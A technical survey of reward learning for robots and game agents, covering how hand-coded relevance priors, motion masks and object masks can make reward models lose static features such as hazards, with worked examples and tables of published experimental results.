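# Hand-coded relevance priors in reward models and the loss of static features

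## Reward models, relevance priors and the meaning of "static"

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, a reward function scores what happens, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the rule it uses to choose actions from its observations) to increase the total score. A reward function is easy to write for a board game but hard to write for a robot that feeds a patient or carries coffee across a desk, because people care about many things at once in such tasks and can rarely put numbers on them. Reward learning replaces the handwritten function with a reward model, a function fitted to human data that scores states or whole executions of a task. The model is then used to train or select behaviour.

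Most of the data come in two forms. With demonstrations, a person performs the task and the learner looks for a reward under which that behaviour makes sense, a problem known as inverse reinforcement learning. The usual assumption is a noisily rational demonstrator, who chooses an execution τ with probability proportional to exp R(τ), where R(τ) adds up the reward along the way. With preferences, a person watches two executions and picks the better one. The standard Bradley-Terry model sets the probability of preferring A to B at

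exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)),

and training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become likely. This probability depends only on the difference R(A) − R(B). Anything that adds the same amount to both executions cancels, and no number of comparisons will reveal it.

### Many rewards fit the same data

Even unlimited data leave the reward underdetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for the common data sources. The best-known ambiguity is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future reward. The additions telescope along an execution, so the best behaviour stays the same. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL,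 Part II*, proves that the behaviour of noisily rational demonstrators alone determines the reward only up to such a potential, and that narrowing it down further requires extra structure, such as a restriction on the form of the reward.

Potential shaping does little harm because it preserves the best policy. Other rewards in the feasible set, the term in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) for all rewards compatible with the feedback, are worse. A constant reward makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration, a degenerate case that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) tries to exclude with added constraints. Preferences can be similarly ambiguous. According to *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), two rewards that differ by a constant can produce identical preferences but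 different best policies in tasks that can end early. For example, if two rewards differ only in that one subtracts 0.2 per step and the other adds 0.1, they rank any two segments of equal length the same way, but the first makes an agent finish quickly and the second makes it delay finishing.

For hazards, the important gap is in the states the demonstrator never visits. An optimal demonstrator who always avoids a hazard leaves no record of hitting it. Skalse and colleagues show that the reward in unvisited states is then effectively unconstrained, as long as it does not make visiting them worthwhile. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, showing that one can change the reward freely wherever the expert goes with probability zero.

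None of this matters if every reward that fits the data leads to the same outcome in use. Skalse and colleagues use this criterion, and most data sources meet it when the task is to compute an optimal policy in the environment that supplied the data. The guarantee does not extend to a changed environment, since they prove that, for rewards that depend on the successor state, a reward consistent with all the training data can take arbitrary values in deployment wherever the dynamics differ. A related problem arises even when the dynamics stay the same. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) point out in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that when the training setup holds a feature constant, demonstrators cannot convey how the robot should treat it.

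### High test accuracy, poor behaviour

In practice, the ambiguity leads to reward models that pass their tests and then train bad policies. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) made the first systematic study of this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They used simulated tasks with a known true reward, including Reacher (a two-jointed arm must touch a target), Feeding (a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth) and Itch Scratching. For their largest dataset, they ran an expert policy 324 times, replacing anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, and used the true reward to label all 52,326 pairs of runs. The labels therefore contained no mistakes, and the reward model's input contained everything the true reward depended on. They then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

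| Task | Reward model's accuracy on unseen pairs | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 |

The failure came from the learned reward rather than the policy optimiser. On Reacher, the failing policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward, while the good policy scored 3.4. The failing policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Angular velocity correlated slightly with reward in the training runs, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The policy then pushed the velocity far beyond anything in the data.

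Angular velocity is a distractor here, meaning an input that varies but has no bearing on the true reward. When Tien and colleagues removed distractors from the reward model's input on Reacher, performance rose almost in proportion to the number removed. This is the simplest argument for a relevance prior. But removing distractors did not help on Feeding, because the main error involved a relevant input. Nearly all runs approached the mouth from the front, so the model rewarded a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance, and the robot moved the spoon past the patient's head. On Itch Scratching, performance stayed poor until the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened.

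Later work has reproduced the failure in other settings. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses six grid-world tasks with planted correlations. In one, the agent must cross a row of lava while holding a glass of water. The ripples die down when it stops, so a reward model can mistake still water for arrival at the goal. Ordinary preference learning earned a mean return of 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five seeds, because some seeds relied on the water and others did not. The authors' method, which selects informative comparisons and sorts the runs into a complete ranking, earned 17.7 with a deviation of 2.0. In another task, the goal was in its usual place in 90% of training episodes and moved at test time. The same method raised the return from 3.5 to 7.2, though the authors say the statistical evidence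 is not particularly strong. Every method did badly when the goal was a door that changed walls.

Stating the reason for a preference sometimes helps a reward model when more data of the same sort might not. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer handling the larger of two cubes when the larger cube always had the same colour. When they swapped the colours, accuracy on the picking task fell from 0.98 to 0.54. With camera images as input, it fell from 0.83 to 0.17, far below chance, so the model had relied almost entirely on colour. Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a sentence such as "the cube is larger" to each comparison and makes the preference depend on the part of the representation aligned with that sentence. With two training tasks, it raised accuracy after the colour swap to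 0.82 and, from camera images, to 0.71. The method changes how the reward model uses its inputs without hiding any of them.

Large pretrained reward models have the same weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) used Robometer, a general-purpose model that scores video of robot executions, to train a robot policy to open the middle drawer. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer rose by 10.9 points. Robometer separated successes from failures well (0.850 on a scale where 0.5 is chance), but it barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures (0.539). On a physical arm, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

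*The Right Kind of Wrong* (Thiruvenkadam, Patel and Bharadhwaj, 2026), which examines Robometer's rewards on individual runs, is the newest result and the one that bears most directly on the choice of prior. In a cup-stacking scene where some cups were already stacked, the model scored the task as about half done before any cup had moved. Training a policy on that reward cut success from 45% to 5%. In a failed pouring run that a human scored at 0.4, the model's score rose to 0.77 on the motion of the cup alone. The same reward model thus gave undue credit to a still scene in one task and to movement in the other. A designer who saw only the stacking error might decide to hide whatever stands still, but that would not fix the pouring error and might make it worse.

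### Relevance priors and masks

A relevance prior is an assumption, fixed before reward learning begins, about which inputs the reward may depend on, such as pixels that move, objects on a list, or regions where people look. It narrows the set of rewards that fit the data, so learning needs less data, and it excludes cues like the joint velocity in Reacher. It may also exclude something that matters, and the training data often cannot show whether it does.

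Designers usually express the prior as a mask, a map m that marks each pixel, object or state variable as kept (1) or ignored (0). A hard mask deletes the ignored inputs. The reward model becomes f(m ⊙ s), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and no later training can recover what the mask set to zero. (Deleting an object from a list, or cropping it out of an image, has the same effect.) A soft mask leaves the inputs in place and adds a penalty to the training loss,

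λ · Σ |f(s with entry j perturbed) − f(s)|, summed over the ignored entries j,

so that the model pays for depending on them. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, draw the same line under the names explicit and implicit masking.

Strong enough evidence in the training data can override a soft mask, so a soft mask tolerates errors better than a hard one. But if an ignored feature never varies in training, the data provide no evidence about its relevance, and a soft mask can lose the feature almost as thoroughly as a hard one.

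### Masking the reward or masking the policy

A mask can be applied to the reward model's input or to the policy's input. If it hides a laptop from the reward model, the robot has no reason to avoid the laptop, even though the policy may still observe it. If the mask hides the laptop only from the policy, the robot is still penalized for every collision in training but can't detect where the laptop is. It can respond by taking routes that are safe on average.

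Tien and colleagues compared reward models on the Feeding task with and without inputs for the food's location (in the mouth, on the floor or on the patient). When the reward model had these inputs, the trained policy succeeded in 97% of runs. Without them it succeeded in 4%, and the robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs even though its own observations lacked the food information, so the policy did not need that information as long as the reward included it.

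The experiment covers only one task, and that task is forgiving for a policy that can't see the food, since a level spoon and a steady approach keep the food in place anyway. Not seeing a hazard would matter more if its location changed each time. When the reward model lost a relevant input, it put extra weight on a joint angle and two components of the action, none of which mattered to the true reward. A mask meant to remove spurious cues can therefore introduce new ones if it also removes a real cause.

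### Three kinds of static feature

"Static" covers three situations, which differ in what the training data can teach about them.

| Kind | Hazard | Goal | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed: identical in every training episode | A river bank that never changes course | A charging dock bolted to one wall | A painted line that the robot must not cross |
| Episode-constant: stays put within an episode, differs between episodes | A laptop left somewhere on the desk | The shelf that holds today's delivery point | A wall layout |
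| Undisturbed: stays still unless the agent disturbs it | A pan of hot oil on the stove | A closed drawer that the robot should open | A glass that must stay upright on the table |

A reward model can handle a fixed feature without any input that represents it. If the riverbank always lies at the same coordinates, the rule "never go west of this line" scores every training episode correctly, but it fails when the robot moves to another river. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, found a model learning a location in place of an object in a small experiment. They tried to teach a robot to avoid a laptop beside a harmless cup by giving corrections that moved the arm away. Every reward model they tried penalized the area where the laptop and cup had first stood instead of the laptop itself. All the models had the laptop in their input,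 but nothing in the data favored the object over the place.

Episode-constant features vary between episodes, so data from enough episodes can reveal them. A prior based on change within an episode can miss them, because they don't change during one. The laptop is the standard example in this literature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) tests learned features with the laptop in a position absent from training, and *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a robot that carries coffee past a laptop in a new place while a person pushes the arm away from it.

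An undisturbed feature looks like background until something goes wrong. How much a reward model can learn about it therefore depends on how many failures the training data contain, and Thiruvenkadam and colleagues note that large robot datasets consist mostly of successes. If a reward model is trained on careful executions, its data may not include any frames of a glass tipping over.

The kind of static feature depends on the training set as much as on the object. The same laptop is fixed if the laboratory never moves it, episode-constant if someone moves it between runs, and undisturbed if the arm can knock it off the desk.

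### When a mask does no harm

A mask aliases two states when it treats them as the same, because the input that separates them is gone. The test for a harmless mask on the reward is short: any two states that it aliases must have equal true reward. In symbols,

if m(s) = m(s′), then R(s) = R(s′).

If the condition holds, the true reward depends only on the masked state, so the mask removes no information needed to compute it. If the condition fails for even one pair of states, any reward model that uses a hard mask must score at least one of the two incorrectly. For a model that scores whole executions, the same test applies to pairs of executions.

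For fixed features, the result of the test depends on which states it covers. The states that matter are those the robot might meet in deployment, and hiding the river bank fails the test over them. It passes over the training states because the bank is in the same place in all of them.

A reward-model mask that passes this test is safe, but one that fails may still do no harm. Misjudging a state does harm only if it changes what the agent does. Regret measures that harm as the true reward lost by following the learned reward instead of the true one. A mask on the policy's input needs a stricter test because the agent must also predict what happens next, and formal sufficiency results add conditions to account for this.

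### The mug and the laptop

A robot carries a full mug across a desk. It earns 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 0.2 for each step, and loses 5 for crossing the laptop. The direct path crosses the laptop and takes 10 steps, while the detour around the laptop takes 14.

| | True reward | Reward with the laptop masked |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 10 − 2 − 5 = 3 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Detour | 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 | 10 − 2.8 = 7.2 |

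Under the true reward, the detour scores 7.2 and the direct path scores 3. When the laptop is hidden from the reward model, the direct path scores higher than the detour, at 8, so the robot takes it, with a regret of 4.2. The aliasing test detects the problem before any training, because a step with the mug above the laptop and a step with the mug above bare desk look identical after masking, but their true rewards differ by 5.

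Ignoring the laptop, the direct path is worth only 0.8 more than the detour. If the penalty for crossing the laptop were 0.5, the direct path's true value would be 7.5, the mask would still fail the test, and the regret would be zero. The 0.8 margin also limits what we can learn from demonstrations. A perfect demonstrator who always takes the detour shows that the penalty is at least 0.8, but that behaviour is equally consistent with a penalty of 1 or 500.

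The score of 8 assumes that the reward model has learned no penalty for the laptop, as would happen if people compared paths only on clear desks. If the laptop is sometimes in the way during these comparisons, the masked model receives contradictory labels for identical inputs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the direct path 69% of the time on a clear desk and 1.5% of the time with the laptop under it. The masked model fits a weighted average of these rates, so it ranks the direct path first unless the laptop is in the way in more than about 28% of comparisons. Above that share, it sends the robot on the detour even when the desk is clear.

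Now suppose the mask applies to the policy instead, and the reward is the true one. The laptop is on the direct path in a fraction p of episodes and never on the detour. A robot that cannot see the laptop has to take the same path in every episode. The direct path earns 8 − 5p on average and the detour 7.2, so training favours the detour once p exceeds 0.16. Compared with a robot that sees the laptop, the blind one loses at most about 0.67 per episode on average, at p = 0.16. If the laptop is always in the way, the blind policy loses nothing, while a policy trained on a reward model without the laptop penalty loses 4.2 in every episode. The numbers are invented, but the Feeding experiment shows the same asymmetry.

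### Listing what the reward must respond to

People need to list the static features that matter before they choose a prior, because the prior will influence what they think to check. Five steps are enough for a first version.

1. Write down every candidate: objects, surfaces, people, and rules that no object carries, such as a height limit. Err on the long side. Merker and colleagues began one experiment with eight candidates on and around a desk and asked a language model which of them a typical person would consider necessary for the task. This pruned the apple, bowl, fork and marker and kept the laptop, the person, the table and the tilt of the mug. Such a filter is handy for clutter. For anything that could hurt someone, its "no" deserves a second look by a person.

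2. Sort the candidates into fixed, episode-constant and undisturbed by going through the training episodes. Automatic checks can mislead at this step. The detector in Merker and colleagues treats a feature that varies widely across demonstrations as poorly taught and one that varies little as well taught. By that rule, a feature that the room itself holds constant would look well taught.

3. For each candidate, describe two states that differ in nothing else and ask whether the true reward differs. If it does, estimate the gap and compare it with the margin between the available behaviours, which was 0.8 for the mug.

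4. Where the answer is unclear, move the object, replay the same robot motion and ask again. In the experiment by Ngui and colleagues, traces that moved the laptop while the arm's motion stayed the same let one of their models attach the cost to the laptop. Their other models drew the danger zone too wide or missed the laptop altogether, and the researchers generated the traces themselves, so the evidence favours the question more than any particular learner.

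5. Put the remaining doubts to the people who will live with the robot, and name the feature. Merker and colleagues had 12 participants give extra demonstrations on a real arm. When the robot said which feature it was uncertain about, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale. When it gave no guidance the reward got worse by 0.018, and when it only showed its current behaviour, by 0.016. The effects are small, but the participants knew all four objectives in every condition, and only the named question produced an improvement.

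## Using motion to decide what the reward sees

Motion is one of the easiest relevance priors to build because it needs only consecutive video frames, with no labels or list of objects. It often picks out the right things, since opening a drawer, catching a ball and dodging an enemy all involve something that moves. How much of the still scene it loses depends on how the designer measures motion and whether the result goes to the policy or the reward.

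### Measuring motion

Frame differencing subtracts the previous frame from the current one, pixel by pixel, and marks a pixel as moving if the difference exceeds a threshold. It can also miss parts of moving objects. When a plain white box slides two pixels to the right, white replaces white across its middle, and only its left and right edges change.

Background subtraction compares each frame with a stored model of the scene instead of the previous frame. It therefore detects a laptop that someone has just put down, even though the laptop is still. However, many background models update themselves and gradually absorb the laptop into the background. The reverse error occurs when an object in the stored background starts to move. The algorithm then detects both the object and the empty space it left behind, which the documentation of *ViBe*, a background subtraction algorithm, calls a ghost.

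Optical flow estimates a vector for every pixel, showing how far and in what direction it moved between two frames. Keeping only the pixels whose vectors exceed some length produces a motion mask. *ACWM-RM* (Hong, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives a complete procedure. The researchers wanted to compare real robot videos with videos generated by a world model (a network that predicts what the camera will see after given actions), focusing on the regions where the robot was doing something.

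1. Run a flow estimator on each pair of adjacent frames.
2. Mark every pixel that moved more than 2 pixels, both where it started and where it ended up.
3. Draw rectangles around connected groups of marked pixels, and discard any rectangle smaller than 0.05% of the frame.
4. Pool the rectangles from the real and the generated video, to catch motion that the generator missed as well as motion that it invented.
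5. Skip the pair of frames if neither video has a rectangle, and discard the clip if this leaves nothing to compare.

The clips run at 8 frames per second, so the second step treats anything slower than 16 pixels per second as still.

Point tracking follows a set of points, often a regular grid, and returns the position of each point in every frame. A still object therefore stays in the output unless a later step converts positions into displacements or labels. *GAUGE* (2026), a tracking method, labels a point static if the standard deviation of its coordinates falls below a threshold, so it groups barely moving objects with the background. *EgoTrack3D* (2026) tracks a 60 × 60 grid over ten frames and counts an object as moving only if a motion score and a direction score both reach 0.1. In *TrackEverything* (2026), the labels can change during a video as objects start or stop moving.

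| Method | Output | Still object, fixed camera | Still object, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame differencing | Pixels that changed | Nothing | Its edges and texture |
| Optical flow | A vector for every pixel | (0, 0), give or take noise | The shift due to the camera |
| Motion mask | Each pixel kept or ignored | Ignored | Kept, if the shift exceeds the threshold |
| Point tracks | Each point's position over time | The same position in every frame | A drifting position |

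The last column matters for any robot with a wrist camera. *C4D* (2025) notes that ordinary two-dimensional point trackers cannot distinguish camera movement from object movement. The usual remedy, which *Back on Track* (2025) uses, is to split the observed motion into a camera part and an object part. A static point has only the camera part, so subtracting that part leaves zero motion. A wrist camera with good motion compensation therefore loses still objects just as a fixed camera does.

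### MOREL: a motion prior on the policy

*Unsupervised Video Object Segmentation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goel, Weng and Poupart, 2018) introduced an early example, MOREL (Motion-Oriented REinforcement Learning). Its prior acts on the policy, and the reward comes unchanged from the Atari games.

Training has two phases. In the first, an agent playing at random collects 100,000 frames. A network takes two consecutive frames, compresses them into 512 numbers, and uses those numbers to predict 20 object masks M₁ to M₂₀, a translation t for each mask, and one translation c for the camera. Together these give the flow at each pixel:

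F = M₁t₁ + M₂t₂ + … + M₂₀t₂₀ + c.

The network uses this flow to warp the second frame back into the first. Training reduces the mismatch between the warped frame and the real first frame, so it needs no object labels. A penalty on each mask multiplied by its translation keeps the masks sparse.

This procedure doesn't encourage masks to cover still objects, because a still object has zero translation and a mask over it would add nothing to the flow or improve the reconstruction. Goel and colleagues note that fixed objects such as treasures, keys and bombs matter in games, so in the second phase, when the agent learns to play, they add a second network for static objects. It has the same image-encoding layers as the segmentation network but starts from random weights, and the policy receives the output of both networks. The segmentation network also continues to train on new frames, which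 helped in Q\*bert, where random play never reaches the second level.

Goel and colleagues tested MOREL on 59 Atari games with two standard training algorithms, A2C and PPO. Their conference poster also reports the number of games where MOREL made little difference.

| Training algorithm | Better with MOREL | Similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 26 | 30 | 3 |
| PPO | 25 | 25 | 9 |

With random initial weights, the two-network design did no better than the standard one despite having twice as many parameters, so the larger network does not explain the gain. How much the static network contributed is less clear, because the version without it also lacked the continued segmentation training.

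In Beam Rider, the prior picked the wrong objects. The segmentation network achieved a low reconstruction error by tracking the decorative light beams, and it ignored the much smaller enemies. Reconstruction error depends on how many pixels change, and the large beams change more pixels than the enemies do. This was not a loss of static features, because the enemies also move. The full MOREL agent still did no worse than the baseline, perhaps because its second network could learn about the enemies from the raw frames.

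That recovery depended on the game score, which still penalised the agent for running into things that the first network had missed.

Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *Motion Perception in Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Objects*, also gave motion to policies, but as an extra input. Every agent received the current image, and some also received optical flow, a mask of the moving object, or the difference from the previous frame. In two three-dimensional tasks, catching a flying ball and bouncing a ball on a pad, the agent with flow learned both tasks, while agents with a single image, a stack of two images or a memory layer did not. The mask helped less than flow in the catching task, because an agent that has to intercept a ball needs its velocity as well as its location. Flow had less of an advantage when the target moved slowly. Adding motion to the current image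 is the safest way to use it in a policy, because the extra input cannot hide a still object.

### A reward built from predicted motion

*Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (Verghese and Atkeson, 2026) bases the reward on how objects move. Its model learns from human demonstrations of a task how points on the relevant objects tend to move next. A robot then earns reward for moving the objects in the same way.

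The training videos come from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, two large collections of first-person video. For a task such as opening a microwave, the researchers retrieve clips with a matching label, use existing vision models to mask the relevant objects, and track a 32 × 32 grid of points. They subtract the average motion of the background points to cancel the movement of the camera wearer's head. A network then learns to predict where each point will be in the next frame from the images, the points' current positions and the fraction of the task that has elapsed.

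To score a robot, they compare the predicted displacement p of each point with its observed displacement q:

r = Σ max( p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖), 0 ).

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two displacements. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed, and the maximum replaces negative values with 0. For example, suppose the model predicts that three points will each move by (2, 0):

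| Point | Predicted | Observed | Cosine | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 / (2 × √2) = 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 4 / (2 × 2) = 1 | 1 |
| C | (2, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2 / (2 × 1) = −1 | 0 |

The reward for this step is 0.71 + 1 + 0 = 1.71. Point C moved backwards and contributes 0, the same as if it had moved sideways. Distance doesn't matter either. If point B had moved by (20, 0), it would still contribute 1, so the formula gives the same reward for opening a door gently as for flinging it open.

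On a physical arm, the researchers started from a policy trained on 10 demonstrations per task and gave it 100 practice episodes, which took 60 to 90 minutes. They compared their reward with VIP, an earlier model that scores an image by its estimated distance in time from the goal. Each figure for a learned reward averages three training runs with 20 trials each.

| Task | Before practice | Motion-prediction reward | VIP |
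|---|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 45.0% | 76.7% ± 20.8 | 23.3% ± 32.1 |
| Fold cloth | 45.0% | 73.3% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 14.4 |
| Wipe counter | 40.0% | 56.7% ± 12.6 | 21.7% ± 10.4 |

In simulation, motion prediction beat VIP on opening a microwave and roughly matched it on opening a cabinet. Each task had only three runs, and the spread on the microwave task is wide, but motion prediction came out ahead on all three.

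One failed episode shows why the motion reward helped. The robot missed the microwave's handle and pulled back anyway. VIP gave the episode some credit because the arm had made the right motions, but the motion reward gave it none because the door had not moved. Motion can therefore be an excellent cue for a static object when the task is to move it, since the object's stillness is then evidence of failure.

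### The glass beside the microwave

If the robot's elbow knocks over a glass on the counter, outside the tracked set, while the three points move as before, the reward is still 1.71 because the sum has no term for the glass. This follows from the formula; Verghese and Atkeson did not test it. It assumes that the sum covers only points on task-relevant objects, as they describe. If the sum also included some background points, the falling glass could raise the score but not lower it, because no term can be negative.

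Static objects can still affect the reward indirectly, because the prediction network receives the whole image. If people in the videos steered a pan around a glass, the predicted path might bend around glasses too, and a robot that ignored the bend would lose a little reward for moving the pan in a different direction. But it would lose no reward for breaking the glass. Videos of tidy kitchens may also contain no examples of steering around a glass.

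Subtracting 1 from the reward at each step makes this problem worse. Verghese and Atkeson did this after finding that the robot avoided finishing the task, because finishing ended the episode and it could collect more reward by continuing to move the objects. With the change, each step scores between −1 and 0. (The previous section described how such a constant can change the best policy when episodes can end early.) Suppose the glass stands between the gripper and the microwave handle, and going around it takes four extra steps. The door does not move during those steps, so the detour loses 4 points before discounting. Knocking the glass over carries no penalty, so the direct route scores higher.

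Adding the glass to the tracked set would not fix this, because the reward uses a cosine. The right prediction for a glass that should stay put is (0, 0), which has no direction, so the formula divides by zero. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers removed training frames in which no point moved by at least 0.5 pixels, but the appendix gives no rule for scoring a motionless point on the robot. It also gives the reward's range as 0 to 1. A plain sum can exceed 1, so the code must include some scaling that the formula omits. Averaging over the three points, for instance, would turn 1.71 into 0.57.

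A common fix is to add a tiny constant to the denominator, but the glass then contributes 0 whether it stands or falls. A real network is also unlikely to predict exactly zero. If it predicts (0.02, −0.01), the cosine counts this noise as much as a large predicted motion, and a glass that happens to fall in that direction gets the maximum score.

The same problem can affect the observed motion. If a tracker's estimate of a still point jitters by a fraction of a pixel in random directions, the clipped cosine averages 1/π, about 0.32, so an untouched door could earn almost a third of the maximum reward. The missed-handle episode earned nothing, so either the tracker was steady or the code suppresses very small motions. *GAUGE* warns that direction is unreliable for points with small motion and filters out static points before comparing directions. Anyone who reimplements the reward should add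 a similar threshold and check the score of a video in which nothing happens.

Tracking every point in the scene doesn't easily solve the problem either. When Verghese and Atkeson removed the object masks, the reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. But that version also lost the correction for camera motion, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of tracking more objects.

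### Comparing distances instead of directions

A reward based on distance can handle a tracked object that should stay still. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GenFlowRL*, generate a plan for how an object should move and compare it with what the robot achieves. They summarise the object's keypoints by their average translation and rotation since the first frame, which reduces tracking noise, and compute

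R = 1 − clip( (observed − planned)² / C, 0, 1 ),

where C sets the tolerance and the clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a glass that should stay put, the planned translation is 0. If it stays, R is 1. If it slides 3 pixels and C is 9, R is 0. Small jitter barely matters, because its square is tiny.

Yu and colleagues apply this to the object the robot manipulates, and they did not test using it to protect a bystander. They also reward the robot for approaching the object, reaching a subgoal and completing the task. A completed task receives the maximum reward of 1 regardless of the flow, so a designer who added a glass would also have to make completion depend on the glass.

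*Beyond Pixels* (2026) criticises GenFlowRL and similar methods for relying on handcrafted functions that take expertise to design. Choosing between cosine and distance, for example, takes expertise because both look like reasonable measures of agreement, but only distance penalises moving something that should have stayed still.

Hong and colleagues instead use motion only to help label the training data, and their reward model receives the whole frame. To decide which of two generated videos is better, they compute two measures of image quality over the entire frame and the same two inside the motion rectangles. They keep the pair only if one video wins on all four. They include the local measures because a still background dilutes errors. If an error fills 1% of the frame and the rest is perfect, the average squared error over the frame is a hundred times smaller than the average inside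 the affected region. The whole-frame measures still cover everything outside the rectangles. Training a world model on the resulting reward improved both image quality and how well the videos followed the robot's actions, but none of the paper's ablations tests how much the motion rectangles contributed.

### Cars that ignore stationary vehicles

Some driver-assistance systems deliberately filter out stationary objects, although they involve no reward learning. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at 74.7 and 72.4 mph, killing three people. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control does not slow down for a detected vehicle unless the sensors have registered it moving. Ford designed it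 this way because signs, overpasses and bridge abutments can look like stopped vehicles, and braking for them would endanger the traffic behind. The owner's manual does not mention the rule. The NTSB attributed both crashes primarily to the drivers' failure to respond, citing distraction in both cases and alcohol in one. Its probable causes do not name the 65 mph rule, but they list the automation's inability to detect and respond to the stationary vehicle as a contributing factor in one crash.

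### When motion is a sound cue

Motion is a sound basis for a reward when success means moving a known object in a known way, the measurement separates the object's motion from the camera's, and nothing that should stay still can be harmed. Opening a microwave in a clear kitchen meets these conditions. If there is a glass on the counter, the reward needs another term that responds to the glass. Fixed and episode-constant features, such as a painted line or a wall layout, also need their own term because they never move, even when the agent crosses the line.

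Using motion in a policy needs less justification than using it to decide what the reward sees. If the policy still receives the current image, as in the experiments by Amiranashvili and colleagues, adding motion doesn't remove any information.

Several symptoms suggest that motion is the wrong cue, or that the designer is measuring it badly:

- The masks settle on large, busy, irrelevant things, as they did on the light beams in Beam Rider. Overlaying the masks on a few minutes of video is usually enough to spot this.

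- The robot fiddles with objects and puts off finishing, as Verghese and Atkeson saw before they shifted their reward.

- The score rises before anything useful has happened. In the failed pouring run described in the previous section, Robometer's score climbed on the motion of the cup alone. A motion reward is open to the same error whenever the result, such as water in a glass, is harder to track than the gesture.

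- The score changes when only the camera moves, or a video of an untouched scene earns more than the minimum.

- Good behaviour includes waiting or holding something steady, but the reward treats it as failure. Under the shifted reward of Verghese and Atkeson, a robot that pauses to let a person reach across the counter loses up to a point per step.

- The preprocessing discards many frames or clips for lack of motion. These may be duplicates, but they may also be the only examples of a robot correctly leaving something alone, so someone should look at a sample before deleting them.

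## Masking everything except listed objects

An object mask keeps the objects on a list of things that matter and removes everything else, so it can keep a stationary glass that a motion mask would remove. This fixes the most obvious fault of motion priors, but the result now depends on what people think to list. They readily name cups, laptops and doors, but are less likely to name the floor, a wall, a river bank or a painted line, which are all static and sometimes dangerous.

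### Building the mask

1. Write the object list. In *SegDAC* (2025), a method that splits a policy's camera image into segments, the list is a few text words such as "robot", "cube" and "background".

2. Find the objects in the image. Verghese and Atkeson, whose motion reward also depends on an object list, use three existing models in a row. A detector that accepts any word as a search term draws a box around the object, a segmentation model turns the box into an outline, and a tracker carries the outline through the rest of the video. They run the detector on five frames and start from the one with the highest score.

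3. Blank everything else, or recode the image so that only the listed objects remain.

4. Train the policy or the reward model on the result.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) compares four versions of the third step, all of which remove the background.

| Form | What remains of a listed object | What else is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Object mask | Its position and appearance | Nothing inside the object |
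| Binary mask | A white box at its position | Color, texture and identity |
| Class mask | A box in a shade that stands for its category | Differences within a category |
| Planes | A white box in a separate image for its category | Differences within a category |

Suppose a place mat of the same size replaces the laptop on the desk. The robot may carry a mug over the mat but not over the laptop. A binary mask cannot distinguish the two because both appear as the same white box. The other three forms can, if the mat and the laptop belong to different categories. Planes also keep both objects when a mug passes over the laptop, whereas a class mask has only one shade per pixel and must hide one of them where they overlap.

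### OCCAM: twelve Atari games without backgrounds

Blüml and colleagues call their approach OCCAM (Object-Centric Attention via Masking). It masks the policy's input. The reward is the game's own score, which still responds to everything on the screen. (Skiing is an exception, because its score is so uninformative that they wrote a new reward for training.)

The researchers trained agents on 12 Atari games using PPO, with 40 million frames of training and three random seeds per input format. One set of agents saw ordinary grayscale pixels, four sets saw the masked formats, and a sixth saw a list of object properties with no image. Each trained agent then played ten games per seed, first in the original game and then in altered versions it had not seen in training. The object boxes came from OCAtari, an existing toolkit for these games, so the experiment did not test an unreliable camera-based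 detector.

In the original games, the masked agents usually matched or beat the pixel agents. One exception was BankHeist, where object masks scored 876 and pixels 1,177. The differences were larger in the altered games. The scores below are means of the middle half of the results.

| Game | Pixels | Object masks | Binary masks | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Boxing, fighters recolored | −2 | 77 | 96 | 99 |
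| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
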